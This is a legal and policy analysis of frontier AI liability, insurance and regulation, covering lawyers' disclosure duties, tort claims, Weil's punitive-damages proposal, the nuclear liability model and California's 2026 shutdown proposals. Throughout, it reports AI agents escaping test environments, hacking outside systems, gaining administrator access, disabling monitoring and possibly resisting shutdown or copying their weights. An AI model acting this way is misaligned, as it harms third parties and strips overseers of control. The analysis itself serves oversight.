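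If the board refuses to stop a clear violation that is reasonably certain to cause the company substantial injury, the Model Rule lets the lawyer reveal confidential information outside the company, but only as far as necessary to prevent that injury. California's version forbids such disclosure, so a lawyer there can keep pressing the board or resign.

The SEC has a separate rule, Part 205, for lawyers who advise on securities filings. It applies to listed companies and to companies that have filed to sell shares to the public. A lawyer who finds evidence of a material violation of securities law or of fiduciary duty must report it to the chief legal officer, or to that officer and the chief executive. If they don't respond appropriately, the lawyer must go to the audit committee, another committee of independent directors, or the full board. For example, the rule would apply if the lawyer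 learned that a prospectus falsely claimed that every model had been independently tested. Part 205 also lets the lawyer tell the SEC when that is necessary to prevent a material violation likely to cause investors substantial financial harm, but it has no equivalent provision for harm to the public.

### Whether a 1% risk is "reasonably certain"

Model Rule 1.6 requires lawyers to keep clients' information confidential, but allows them to reveal what is necessary "to prevent reasonably certain death or substantial bodily harm". The harm doesn't have to result from a crime. New York's rule uses the same words. Illinois requires lawyers to disclose in these circumstances.

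Suppose a general counsel learns that an unreleased model has a 1% chance of killing a million people, and the board has decided to release it anyway. The expected number of deaths is 10,000. The official comment on Rule 1.6 gives some support for disclosure, because it treats harm as reasonably certain if there is a "present and substantial threat" that someone will suffer it later. In the comment's example, a lawyer whose client has accidentally released toxic waste into a town's water supply may warn the authorities, even though nobody can say which residents will fall ill.

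The comparison fails because the risks are distributed differently. If 1,000 people drink the water and each has an independent 1% chance of fatal illness, about ten will die on average, and the chance that nobody dies is about one in 23,000. Some death is therefore reasonably certain. The AI model's expected loss is a thousand times greater than the town's, but there is a 99% chance that nobody dies, so no death is close to certain.

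A lawyer could still argue that "substantial" should reflect the size of the harm as well as its probability, as judges have done when interpreting "endanger" in environmental law. But many AI researchers put the risk of extinction at 5% or more, so under that reading any lawyer at a frontier developer who agreed with them could claim a right to reveal the company's secrets, and in Illinois might have a duty to. A court or disciplinary body would probably reject that result and hold that 1% isn't enough. It would be more likely to accept disclosure if the danger was already under way, for example if a model had escaped and was interfering with hospital equipment. The lawyer would also have to reasonably believe that disclosure was necessary, which is hard to show if the company has already made the danger public or the authorities already know of it.

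California's rule requires a lower probability of harm but covers only criminal acts. A lawyer may reveal confidences to prevent a criminal act that the lawyer reasonably believes is "likely" to cause death or substantial bodily harm. A 1% chance isn't likely in the ordinary sense. Releasing a dangerous model isn't a crime in itself, and breaking SB 53 leads only to civil penalties, so a California lawyer might have to stay silent even if the risk were 60%. The exception fits better if the lawyer learns that a customer is using the model to plan a murder. Before disclosing, the lawyer must, where reasonable, try to persuade the client to prevent the harm.

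These limits apply to a lawyer who acts against the client's wishes. The company can authorize a report to the state at any time, even when no statute requires one. A general counsel worried about a 1% risk should therefore ask the board for permission to report it, and make sure the minutes record the request and the board's answer.

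## Liability and insurance when the harm could exceed any company's assets

People injured by an AI model can sue its developer under tort law, the ordinary law of compensation for injury. Suppose an unreleased model escapes from a test and shuts down a regional power grid for ten days, killing four hundred people and costing businesses $20 billion. The frontier AI statutes don't let these victims sue under them, so their lawyers would have to fit the disaster into older kinds of claim, which judges developed for smaller accidents.

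### Negligence

In negligence, a claimant must prove that the developer owed a duty of care, that it omitted a precaution worth its cost under the Hand formula, and that the omission caused the injury. If the test computer still had a route to the internet, the families of the dead could point to a cheap step that the developer skipped. Their case would be stronger if the developer's own safety framework required isolated tests.

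A negligence claim is much harder to win if the developer took every known precaution. Not training the model may have been the only sure way to prevent the disaster, but courts usually consider how carefully a defendant did something rather than whether it should have done it at all. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, argues in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* that the two main gaps in current law are the need to prove negligence and the limited availability of punitive damages, which courts award on top of compensation.

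Since January 2026, a California statute, AB 316, has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system acted autonomously. A developer can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable, or that a terrorist who used its model is the real cause. The second argument is weak if the developer's own tests had shown that the model could help a terrorist.

Businesses would recover little of their $20 billion. In the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), California's Supreme Court held that businesses near a huge gas leak could not sue in negligence for lost income when they had suffered no injury or property damage. Most of the losses from a blackout or a payments system failure are of this kind.

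### Product liability

Product liability applies to companies that sell defective goods. The claimant must show that a defect in the product's design, manufacture or warnings caused the injury. Many states require proof that a safer design was feasible, which is difficult when researchers disagree about whether one exists. In California, by contrast, once the claimant shows that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks (*Barker v. Lull Engineering*, 1978).

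Courts have only begun to decide whether an AI model is a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a claim over a teenager's suicide proceed against the chatbot company Character.AI, treating its app as a product for claims about the app's design. The parties later agreed to settle. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026. Two of the ten counts are for product liability, and The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI* calls them the most consequential. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reported that eight more states sued the company on 14 October in separate but coordinated cases. These suits concern harm to individual users, but the rulings could settle what a claimant has to prove after a much larger accident.

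The victims of the blackout would probably have no product claim, because the developer never sold the model that escaped. The same would be true of any disaster during training or testing. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive expressly covers software and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It has no cap on damages, but only individuals can claim, so businesses would again have no claim.

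### Strict liability for dangerous activities

A company that blasts with dynamite must pay for the damage it causes even if it took every reasonable precaution. American courts apply this rule, called strict liability, to uncommon activities that create a highly significant risk even when done carefully. Weil argues in *Your AI Breaks It?* that courts should treat frontier AI development like blasting or keeping a tiger. Victims would then have to prove only that the model caused their injuries and that the injuries came from the danger that makes the activity subject to strict liability.

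Judges have been slow to add to the list of abnormally dangerous activities, for which a company is liable even if it was careful. In *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v. American Cyanamid* (1990), Richard Posner refused to add the shipping of a toxic chemical by rail, because ordinary care would have prevented the spill, so negligence law could deal with it. An AI developer would make the same argument, but in doing so it would admit that a careful company could have contained its model.

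The developer's better argument is that AI is in common use, since hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots. The victims would answer that only a handful of companies train frontier models. Even if the victims won that point, the judge would have to find the risk highly significant, and because the danger has never materialised, the evidence would be experts' disputed estimates.

### Public nuisance and California's suit against OpenAI

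A public nuisance is a substantial and unreasonable interference with a right the public shares, such as clean air or safe streets. The state can sue without identifying individual victims and can ask the court to end the danger as well as punish past conduct. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a California appeal court upheld an order making three companies pay to remove lead paint from old homes, because they had promoted the paint while knowing it was hazardous. The companies later settled for $305 million. Courts elsewhere have been less willing to apply nuisance law to business risks. In 2021, Oklahoma's Supreme Court threw out a $465 million award against Johnson & Johnson over opioids, partly because a lawful product had caused the harm.

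California's suit against OpenAI, filed on 16 November 2026, will test the nuisance theory on AI. The state relies on a section of the Civil Code that lets a public body abate a nuisance, and on the Unfair Competition Law. In the complaint, the California Attorney General's Office calls the July attack on Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI removed safeguards from models it knew to be dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment. The office adds that OpenAI's agents also gained administrator-level access to the company's own critical systems. According to IBTimes UK, the state argues that the damage unsafe testing could do to companies, public bodies and ordinary people online outweighs its value to society.

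The unfair competition claim covers both the break-ins and OpenAI's statements about safety. The state doesn't have to show that any particular customer relied on a misleading statement, only that the public was likely to be deceived. It seeks civil penalties, the surrender of profits, restitution of money or property gained through unfair competition, and an order requiring OpenAI to install monitoring systems and secure its test environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). That order would matter more to the public than the penalties. California Attorney General Rob Bonta's office objected in its announcement of the suit, *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's experiments.

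OpenAI answered that every major laboratory has the same problem. It also told the Associated Press that it had created a framework for identifying agents that depart from its instructions or goals. The framework could help OpenAI argue that no further order is necessary. The state will cite OpenAI's disclosure in October that agents inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. A company cannot defend against a nuisance claim by showing that others have the same problem, though a judge may consider this when deciding what is reasonable.

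OpenAI could also argue that a break-in at a private company infringes that company's rights, not the public's. California can partly answer this by citing the incidents involving foreign government databases and widely used code repositories. Bonta, quoted in CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, called the July attack "only one of 80 known incidents", but IBTimes UK points out that the 80 are losses of control that OpenAI itself reported, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

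### Suing over a danger before the disaster

California can go to trial although nobody is known to have been hurt. The alleged intrusions have already happened, and a misleading statement is unlawful whether or not an accident follows. A suit over a future catastrophe alone would be harder, and the lawyers in Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* doubted that anyone could bring one successfully.

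The most useful precedent for such a suit is *Village of Wilsonville v. SCA Services* (1981), in which the Illinois Supreme Court ordered a company to close a chemical waste landfill and remove the waste, although no one had yet fallen ill. The court found it highly probable that the site would cause substantial injury. Few experts would say that of any single AI model. But Justice Howard Ryan wrote in a separate opinion that a lower probability should be enough for such an order if the possible harm is severe. A court that adopted his view could take a 1% risk of mass death seriously, though it would still need credible evidence for that estimate.

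Public Citizen and three other non-profits sued five AI developers in November. In the complaint, filed by Platkin LLP, they cite both the companies' warnings of extinction and recent incidents, including an attempt to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library and a false report that an AI agent sent to the Philadelphia police. Hetzscholdt (2026), in *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX*, finds the evidence that models circumvent controls credible but the existential claims speculative. A judge who agreed could order better containment without deciding whether AI might cause human extinction.

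### What legislators took out

Several legislators tried to make these claims easier. California's vetoed bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to take reasonable care against critical harm. For a first violation, the maximum penalty would have been 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, rising to 30% for later violations. For a $1 billion training run, those maximums would have been $100 million and $300 million. Before the veto, amendments had limited these penalties to cases of actual harm or an imminent threat to public safety. SB 53 contains no duty of reasonable care, and its maximum penalty is $1 million.

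The version of New York's RAISE Act that passed in 2025 prohibited large developers from deploying a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but a 2026 amendment removed the prohibition. A 2025 Rhode Island bill would have made developers strictly liable to people other than the user when a model did something that would be a tort if a human had done it, but it did not pass that year. The European Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive in 2025. Developers welcomed rules they could follow without guessing what a jury would later call unreasonable. But a company can comply with every frontier AI statute and still leave the victims of a disaster with only the legal claims that existed before those statutes.

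### Why a company with limited assets takes too little care

Winning a judgment doesn't help much if the defendant can't pay. The California utility PG&E filed for bankruptcy in 2019 with an estimated $30 billion of wildfire liabilities, and the trust it set up has paid victims about 70% of their approved claims. PG&E still had a network worth keeping in business, whereas an AI developer whose model had just caused a catastrophe might have little left to sell.

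When a company could cause more harm than it can pay for, liability gives it too little reason to take precautions. The economist Steven Shavell called this the judgment-proof problem in 1986. Suppose a developer worth $1 trillion could spend $5 billion on a precaution that removes a 1-in-1,000 chance of a $20 trillion accident. The precaution saves society $20 billion on average. But the developer can lose only its own $1 trillion, so the precaution saves it just $1 billion on average, less than the $5 billion price, and it has a financial reason to skip it. The same would be true if the accident cost $200 trillion, because the developer pays nothing for damage beyond its own value.

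A company can make the problem worse by moving dangerous work into a subsidiary with few assets. Courts sometimes hold a parent company liable, but usually only if it abused the corporate form. Florida is suing OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally, and its Attorney General accuses him of "reckless and willful conduct". No individual could pay for a catastrophe, but an executive who might lose everything he owns may take more care than one who risks only the company's money.

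### Weil's proposal

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Gabriel Weil argues that most of the expected harm from AI lies in disasters after which compensation would be impossible. He would therefore use punitive damages to make developers pay for that harm in advance, when a smaller accident brings them to court. His proposal is comparable to a carbon tax, which economists often recommend so that polluters pay for the damage they impose on others.

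Let U be the expected loss that no court could ever compensate, and q the probability that the developer loses a smaller "warning" case first. The punitive damages D must satisfy:

D = U ÷ q

If U is $10^11 and q is 1 in 100:

D = $10^11 ÷ 0.01 = $10^13

A developer with a 1% chance of having to pay $10 trillion in damages expects to pay $100 billion, which equals the expected loss it imposes on others. But no company could pay $10 trillion, which is nearly seven times the $1.5 trillion valuation expected for Anthropic before its listing. The $100 billion estimate of the expected loss isn't extreme. At $14.2 million per life, it corresponds to a chance of extinction of about one in 1.2 million. If the chance of extinction were 1%, and the chance of having to pay were still 1%, the damages would need to be more than $100 quadrillion.

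The developer's limited assets therefore weaken the incentive again. The table assumes that U is $100 billion and the developer can pay at most $1 trillion.

| Chance of a warning case | Damages required | Expected payment | Share of the loss charged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | $1 trillion | $100 billion | all |
| 1 in 100 | $10 trillion | $10 billion | a tenth |
| 1 in 1,000 | $100 trillion | $1 billion | a hundredth |

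Even a tenth is a great improvement on the present, when the developer's expected payment for this harm is zero. But the proposal works best for dangers that usually give a warning, so it is least useful against a catastrophe that comes without one. The probability q is also lower because the victim may not sue, may lose at trial or may settle privately.

Weil has since proposed, in a talk announced by Harvard College (2026), combining punitive damages with strict liability and compulsory insurance that increases with a model's dangerous capabilities. Developers would have to find an insurer before releasing a model. If the required cover were near $10 trillion, the rule would effectively ban the release.

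### The critics and Weil's replies

A developer that fears punitive damages might work to prevent the small accidents that lead to lawsuits but do little about the large ones. For instance, it could train a model never to attack an outside network during tests without fixing the cause of that behavior. Weil acknowledges this danger and would allow punitive damages only to the extent that the most cost-effective ways of preventing the small accident would also have reduced the uncompensable risk.

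Under his rule, a developer whose chatbot told a patient to take a fatal dose of medicine would pay little beyond compensation, because better medical answers do almost nothing to prevent a loss of control over AI. A developer whose agent disabled its monitoring and shut down a hospital would pay far more. The rule gives developers the right incentive, but a jury would have to decide how much the risk of extinction falls when monitoring improves, and experts' estimates of that risk can differ by a factor of hundreds.

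The Constitution is another obstacle. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. If the victims of a warning case received $50 million, a punitive award of nine times that would be $450 million, about one 22,000th of $10 trillion. The Court also held in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007) that a jury may not punish a defendant for injuring people outside the case, and the damages Weil proposes are for a risk to everyone. His supporters could cite *TXO v. Alliance Resources* (1993), where the Court upheld $10 million in punitive damages on a $19,000 loss, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done far more harm, but that award was still far smaller than $10 trillion. Congress could avoid the problem by charging developers $100 billion before release instead of $10 trillion after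 an accident, but an agency would then have to estimate the risk without a warning case to learn from.

Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung object more broadly that tort law is a useful "gap-filler" until administrative regulation arrives but has limited power to control frontier AI risk. Weil (2024) replied in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that liability directly addresses the central problem, which is that developers create risks for other people without bearing the cost. He added that liability leaves the choice of precautions to the companies, which know their models best. This argument is good when a company could pay for the accident. For larger accidents, his scheme needs compulsory insurance and punitive damages that current law doesn't allow, so a legislature would have to act before liability could become the main form of AI governance.

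Some readers doubted that courts would enforce such a judgment. One commenter on *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* suggested that nobody would dare to sue a company that negligently killed a million people, even though a company that killed one person would be sued. A government might well rescue a developer on which its armed forces and hospitals depended. Weil says that most of his critics doubt either the risk or the proposal's political feasibility, and that few who accept the risk dispute the proposal's merits. But political feasibility is a serious difficulty, because legislators have readily dropped much milder provisions.

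### What insurers will cover

An insurer can limit a policyholder's carelessness by charging more for dangerous conduct or refusing to cover it. To do that, it needs past claims to set the price, and customers who don't all suffer losses at once. Suppose 10,000 businesses each have a 1% chance of an AI accident in a year. If the accidents are independent, the insurer can expect about 100 claims. If the businesses all use the same model and a flaw in it would affect them all at once, the insurer faces a 99% chance of no claims and a 1% chance of 10,000. The average is still 100, but the insurer needs enough capital to pay 10,000 claims in one year.

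Insurers have begun to limit their exposure. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a broader exclusion for policies that protect directors and professionals. A general counsel should check the directors' policy at each renewal, because a board that approves a risky release may no longer have cover for claims about it. The *Financial Times* reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks, although one source said the amount was much lower. Even $300 million would cover less than 2% of the $20 billion that businesses lose in the blackout example.

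Anthropic told investors that a catastrophe might exceed the capacity of any single insurer and "potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", Nolan reported. Reinsurers, which insure other insurers, had roughly $750 billion of capital worldwide in 2025. The federal fund for victims of the September 11 attacks paid families about $2 million on average for each death. At that rate, compensation for a million deaths would total $2 trillion, more than twice the reinsurers' capital, before any property damage.

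Compulsory insurance would also conflict with existing California law, which doesn't let companies insure against punitive damages because an insured company would escape the punishment. This objection is much weaker against Weil's scheme, which uses these damages to charge companies for risk rather than to punish them, but the legislature would still have to change the rule.

### The nuclear model

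Congress faced a similar problem with nuclear power in 1957. Private insurers would cover a reactor for only $60 million, while a government study put the property damage from a severe accident at up to $7 billion. The Price-Anderson Act added $500 million of federal coverage and capped liability at the combined $560 million. Congress later replaced most of the federal money for commercial reactors with a pool funded by the industry, and in 2024 it extended the act for 40 years, to 2065.

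The owner of each large reactor site must carry $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, every reactor owner in the country pays up to about $166 million per reactor, including a 5% surcharge for claims and legal costs. With about 95 reactors, these payments could total nearly $15.8 billion, bringing the two layers together to about $16.3 billion. Owners pay no more than about $25 million per reactor in a year, so collecting the full amount would take almost seven years. If damage exceeds the combined total, Congress has promised to take whatever action it finds necessary to compensate the public, but it has not committed a sum in advance.

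In return for the cap, the companies must give up most of their usual defences after a serious release of radiation, so victims don't have to prove negligence. The money covers anyone legally responsible, including suppliers, which avoids years of argument over whom to sue. The pool also gives each owner a reason to care about safety at the others' plants. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the owners set up an institute to inspect one another's plants, and the industry's mutual insurer uses the institute's ratings when setting premiums. The accident led to about $71 million in claims and legal costs, well within the private insurance. The Fukushima disaster in Japan has led to more than ¥10 trillion in compensation, several times the American cap.

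If ten AI developers each promised to pay $10 billion after an accident at any of them, the pool would total $100 billion. That would cover the blackout many times over and might give Anthropic, Google and OpenAI a reason to inspect one another's test environments. It would be harder to set up than the nuclear pool because a reactor has a fixed site and a licensed operator, while thousands of companies may run copies of a model. A foreign developer that releases its model openly could also stay outside the pool. One large accident could bankrupt several members, especially if they had invested in each other.

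A liability cap would further weaken developers' incentive to take care. Duke Power's opponents raised this objection to the nuclear cap, and the Supreme Court answered in *Duke Power Co. v. Carolina Environmental Study Group* (1978) that strict licensing and the owner's fear of losing its reactor still encouraged safety. An AI developer would risk its business too, but no American agency licenses frontier models. If Congress capped AI developers' liability without also requiring licences, they would get the same financial protection as reactor owners without the inspections that justified it.

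## How regulators can set, check and enforce rules

The state frontier AI laws let a regulator read a developer's documents and seek penalties for violations, but the regulator cannot use them to stop a release. A stronger law could require outside audits, make developers justify each model before releasing it, require developers to have a license, or let officials order a shutdown. The choice determines whether the developer or the regulator bears the burden of proof.

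### Five instruments and their burdens of proof

| Instrument | Who must prove what | Main advantage when evidence is thin | Main cost if the risk is small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure with verification | The state must prove that a developer broke a rule or misled people | Produces evidence for later rules | Staff time and some lost secrecy |
| Independent audit | The developer must satisfy an outsider that it followed the rules | Can find failures before an accident does | Fees, and outsiders' access to sensitive systems |
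| Approval before release | The developer must show that each model is safe enough | Can stop a release that nobody could reverse | Safe models arrive late |
| Licensing | The developer must show that it is fit to do the work | Covers training and internal use as well as release | Fewer new competitors |
| Emergency halt | The state must show an imminent danger | Costs little until officials use it | Customers lose a service after a false alarm |

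Suppose a safety test catches 90% of dangerous models but also flags 20% of safe ones. If one model in 100 is dangerous, then among 1,000 models the test stops nine of the ten dangerous ones and delays 198 of the 990 safe ones. It therefore delays 22 safe models for each dangerous one it stops. If only one model in 10,000 is dangerous, the ratio rises to about 2,200 to one. Delaying that many safe models might still be worthwhile if the dangerous model could kill millions of people, but not if the worst it could do is cause a short power cut.

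Requiring approval before release is easiest to justify when a release can't be undone. A developer that waits three months can still release its model, but it can't recall weights it has published. It can withdraw a model that runs only on its own servers, so the argument for prior approval is weaker there, unless the model might copy itself elsewhere. Delay can also cause irreversible harm, for example if patients die waiting for a treatment. A regulator could reduce this harm by requiring approval only for models above a capability threshold.

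A developer seeking approval would usually submit a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Britain began requiring safety cases for offshore oil platforms after the 1988 Piper Alpha fire killed 167 people, and an operator can't run a platform until the regulator accepts its case. In *Safety Cases* (2024), Joshua Clymer and colleagues described the main arguments an AI developer could make: that its model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that outside controls would prevent one, or that the model is trustworthy even though it could do harm. The first argument gets harder to make as models become more capable, and the third is hard to support when models may detect that staff are testing them.

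A safety case can also be a formality. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people aboard. Charles Haddon-Cave found in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that the people preparing its safety case had assumed the aircraft was already safe. An AI regulator would need staff who can find flaws in a developer's argument, or requiring approval would cause delay without improving safety.

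Licensing puts the heaviest burden on developers. Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes a long dispute over whether to regulate AI models or the ways people use them. Those who prefer to regulate uses fear "burdensome licensing regimes" for developers. Their opponents reply that rules for a few developers leave thousands of users free, and the paper notes that rules on uses can be just as onerous, often more so. In *Regulating AI Development*, Steven Koonin (2026), a physicist at the Hoover Institution, argues that governments can feasibly regulate how people use AI within their borders, but that structural constraints weaken traditional regulation of development at the global frontier. A licence that slowed American laboratories would reduce the total risk less if foreign ones caught up. The strength of this objection depends on how far ahead the licensed companies are.

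An emergency power to halt models does not restrict ordinary releases. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, argued in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that standards, verification and transparency may all move too slowly if officials learn that a catastrophe is imminent. But an emergency power works only alongside monitoring and fast incident reports, because officials can't respond to a danger they don't know about. Hugging Face had stopped the July 2026 attack before OpenAI traced the attack to its own test, so a shutdown order would have come too late.

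### The veto of SB 1047 and "trust but verify"

California nearly adopted a stricter law in 2024. SB 1047 would have required developers to write a safety protocol before training a model, build in a way to shut it down, assess its risks, and undergo outside audits, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. He wrote that regulation needed to be based on "empirical evidence and science", and objected to strict standards for "even the most basic functions" of a large model, as quoted in R Street's *California's AI contradiction*.

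Newsom then appointed a working group whose leaders included Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist who had opposed the bill (TIME, *California AI Policy Report Warns of ‘Irreversible Harms’*). The group's *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) first set out the "trust but verify" approach, and SB 53 followed within months. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes SB 53 as a compromise that required transparency instead of giving the state control.

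The November 2026 Carnegie report by Ziosi, lead writer Scott Singer and eleven others explains that policymakers who act early may lock in ineffective rules, while those who wait may leave society exposed. SB 53 is supposed to ease this dilemma by making companies produce evidence that legislators can use to write better rules later. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* likewise presents disclosure as a source of the information that later policy will need.

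SB 53 relies more on trusting developers than on checking what they do. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) summarises the state laws as oversight through transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. In California, a developer can comply with all of these without any outsider testing its models. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) also criticises the law for having no dedicated regulator. The attorney general and the Office of Emergency Services share the work with the Department of Technology, which recommends updates each year, so no agency has complete information. Ziosi and her co-authors accept that California must strengthen its evaluation system and ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

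The approach is reasonable if warnings arrive before a catastrophe and legislators act on them. The escapes of 2026 were such a warning, and California responded within four months with proposals that revived much of SB 1047, but it has not yet enacted them.

### California's November recommendations

*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) proposes that California set minimum standards instead of leaving them to companies. Developers would undergo independent testing and verification throughout training, development and deployment. They would also report more incidents and prepare verified plans for shutting down their models. Newsom's government published the proposals on 18 November 2026, after taking advice from four outside experts.

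CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* adds that the deadline for reporting critical safety incidents would fall from 15 days to 48 hours, and that whistleblower protection would extend to contractors and former employees. Wiblin's *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* says developers would have to report any loss of control, even if nobody was injured. This would close the gap that let the Hugging Face attack go unreported under SB 53.

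The emergency power would apply when officials had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing human control. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, which summarises an Anadolu Agency report, the order would take effect immediately, and the developer could ask a court to suspend it. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the danger, and lift the order once the danger had passed. The Office of Emergency Services would then investigate what had happened.

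Shutting down a model may be technically difficult. Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours and supports the plan, says developers would have to test for ways a shutdown could fail. The model might resist or copy its weights elsewhere, or an outsider might gain access to the controls.

The state would also gain the power to limit recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. Developers would report every quarter how they divide their computing power, and the state could cap the share that goes to AI systems doing AI research. Under a 20% cap, a developer using 40% would have to halve that share, but it could try to avoid this by relabeling the work. Wiblin therefore wants a definition of AI research that closes this loophole.

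By his account, developers would have to prove to the evaluators that they comply. If they couldn't, a court could make proof of compliance a condition of developing further models. A developer could start without permission, but if it failed to prove compliance, it would be in much the same position as a company that had lost its licence.

None of this is law. CalMatters' *Newsom plans executive order to fast-track AI safety laws* (2026) reported on 2 December that four legislators had drafted bills and that Newsom planned an order the following week to help agencies prepare. KALW's *Newsom raises possibility of calling special legislative session* (2026) reported that the new legislature was due to meet briefly on 7 December and then break until 4 January 2027, when Governor-elect Xavier Becerra takes office. Becerra has promised standards, independent verification, full incident reporting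 and "real shutdown authority", but he did not list the cap on self-improvement.

An ordinary bill passed in California's regular 2027 session would take effect in January 2028. Under the state's constitution, an ordinary bill passed in a special session takes effect on the 91st day after the session ends, although CalMatters reported that a special session would allow a law to take effect immediately. An urgency bill takes effect on signing but needs a two-thirds vote in both houses, a majority that Democrats hold.

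### How each government checks

Illinois is the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers, which will take place yearly from 2028, according to Mondaq's *AI* (2026). The audits can catch a developer that skipped a test it promised to run, but they are less useful against one that committed to very little in its framework.

California has started by setting rules for who can audit AI. SB 813, signed in September 2026, creates a system for approving independent verification organisations, which will assess the safety of AI models. AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence. Governor Newsom ordered officials to publish the criteria for verification organisations by 1 May 2027 and complete key work on the register by 1 December 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent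 Oversight*. Neither law requires frontier developers to hire auditors or verification organisations. An AI governance specialist told CIO Dive that the system was a first step towards one with more compulsory audits.

New York is building more of its capacity inside the state. The Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) will administer the RAISE Act, and large frontier developers must register with the state through an online portal by 1 January 2027. A new centre at Binghamton University, with $55 million in donations and capital, will evaluate advanced AI systems and help DIGIT review safety frameworks, The Paypers reported. This gives officials a source of technical advice that developers didn't choose. The RAISE Act doesn't let DIGIT block a model's release, so a bad evaluation would lead to public criticism or an investigation instead.

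The EU's AI Office has stronger powers. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission, acting through the office, has been able to demand information from the provider of a general-purpose model and fine it for a breach. It can also demand access to a model to evaluate it, and appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. If an evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk, the Commission can require the provider to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The EU appointed 60 independent experts in June, according to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). The AI Act allows the EU's scientific panel to alert the office to a dangerous model.

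These powers are of little use if the office never learns of incidents. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* found that OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a library of shared software, and had not said whether it reported a June breach of an Australian government health portal. LawAI blames this partly on uncertainty about which events companies must report. It recommends interpreting the reporting duty more broadly and giving companies better incentives to report voluntarily. The Commission could publish guidance on escapes from test environments without waiting for an amendment to the act.

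### Who pays the auditors

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, used about $400,000 of computing credits to investigate the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI supplied the credits free, and METR did its analysis with a model from the same family as the attacking models, The Next Web reported. METR still published findings that were unflattering to OpenAI, but an evaluator that depends on a company for access and computing has a reason to stay on good terms with it. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure" to maintain good relationships with the laboratories, according to CalMatters.

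*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Esther Duflo and colleagues, describes a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat that suggests a remedy. Factories there had hired and paid their own pollution auditors. The researchers randomly assigned some factories to a different system, in which the researchers chose which factories each auditor visited, a central fund paid auditors a fixed fee, and other staff repeated some of the measurements. Auditors in the new system were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories reduced their pollution.

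California's advisers similarly suggest that officials assign evaluations instead of letting companies choose their auditors. The state could also withdraw the licence of an auditor that wasn't independent or competent enough. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) goes further, proposing a federal law under which the government would do most of the examining itself and eventually assign a private verifier for each kind of risk.

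Repeating an AI evaluation is harder than measuring smoke again, because a model's answers vary and the model may behave differently when it detects a test. A regulator can still require developers to keep the exact model version, the prompts and the full logs, so that a second team can repeat part of the work. Developers should pay for audits through a levy, since they create the risk, but an auditor's pay shouldn't depend on its findings.

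### Federal testing and federal pressure

The US government's own testing unit, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI, formerly CAISI), has a small budget. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). That would pay for only the computing in 25 investigations as expensive as METR's. In November the centre had no permanent head, and former officials said that staff had begun reporting informally to the White House.

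The centre has also stopped publishing its assessments. White House officials told it to stop in June while they put a new executive order into effect, according to people familiar with the matter cited in Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. If officials withhold every result, outsiders can't tell a careful assessment from a politically convenient one, though secrecy can be justified for a test that shows how to attack a power grid.

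People who can test frontier models are scarce everywhere. The Carnegie report had 13 writers, one of whom now works for California's Office of Emergency Services and another for Anthropic, and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI. Agencies need conflict-of-interest rules that still let them hire from AI laboratories, because few people elsewhere have the experience.

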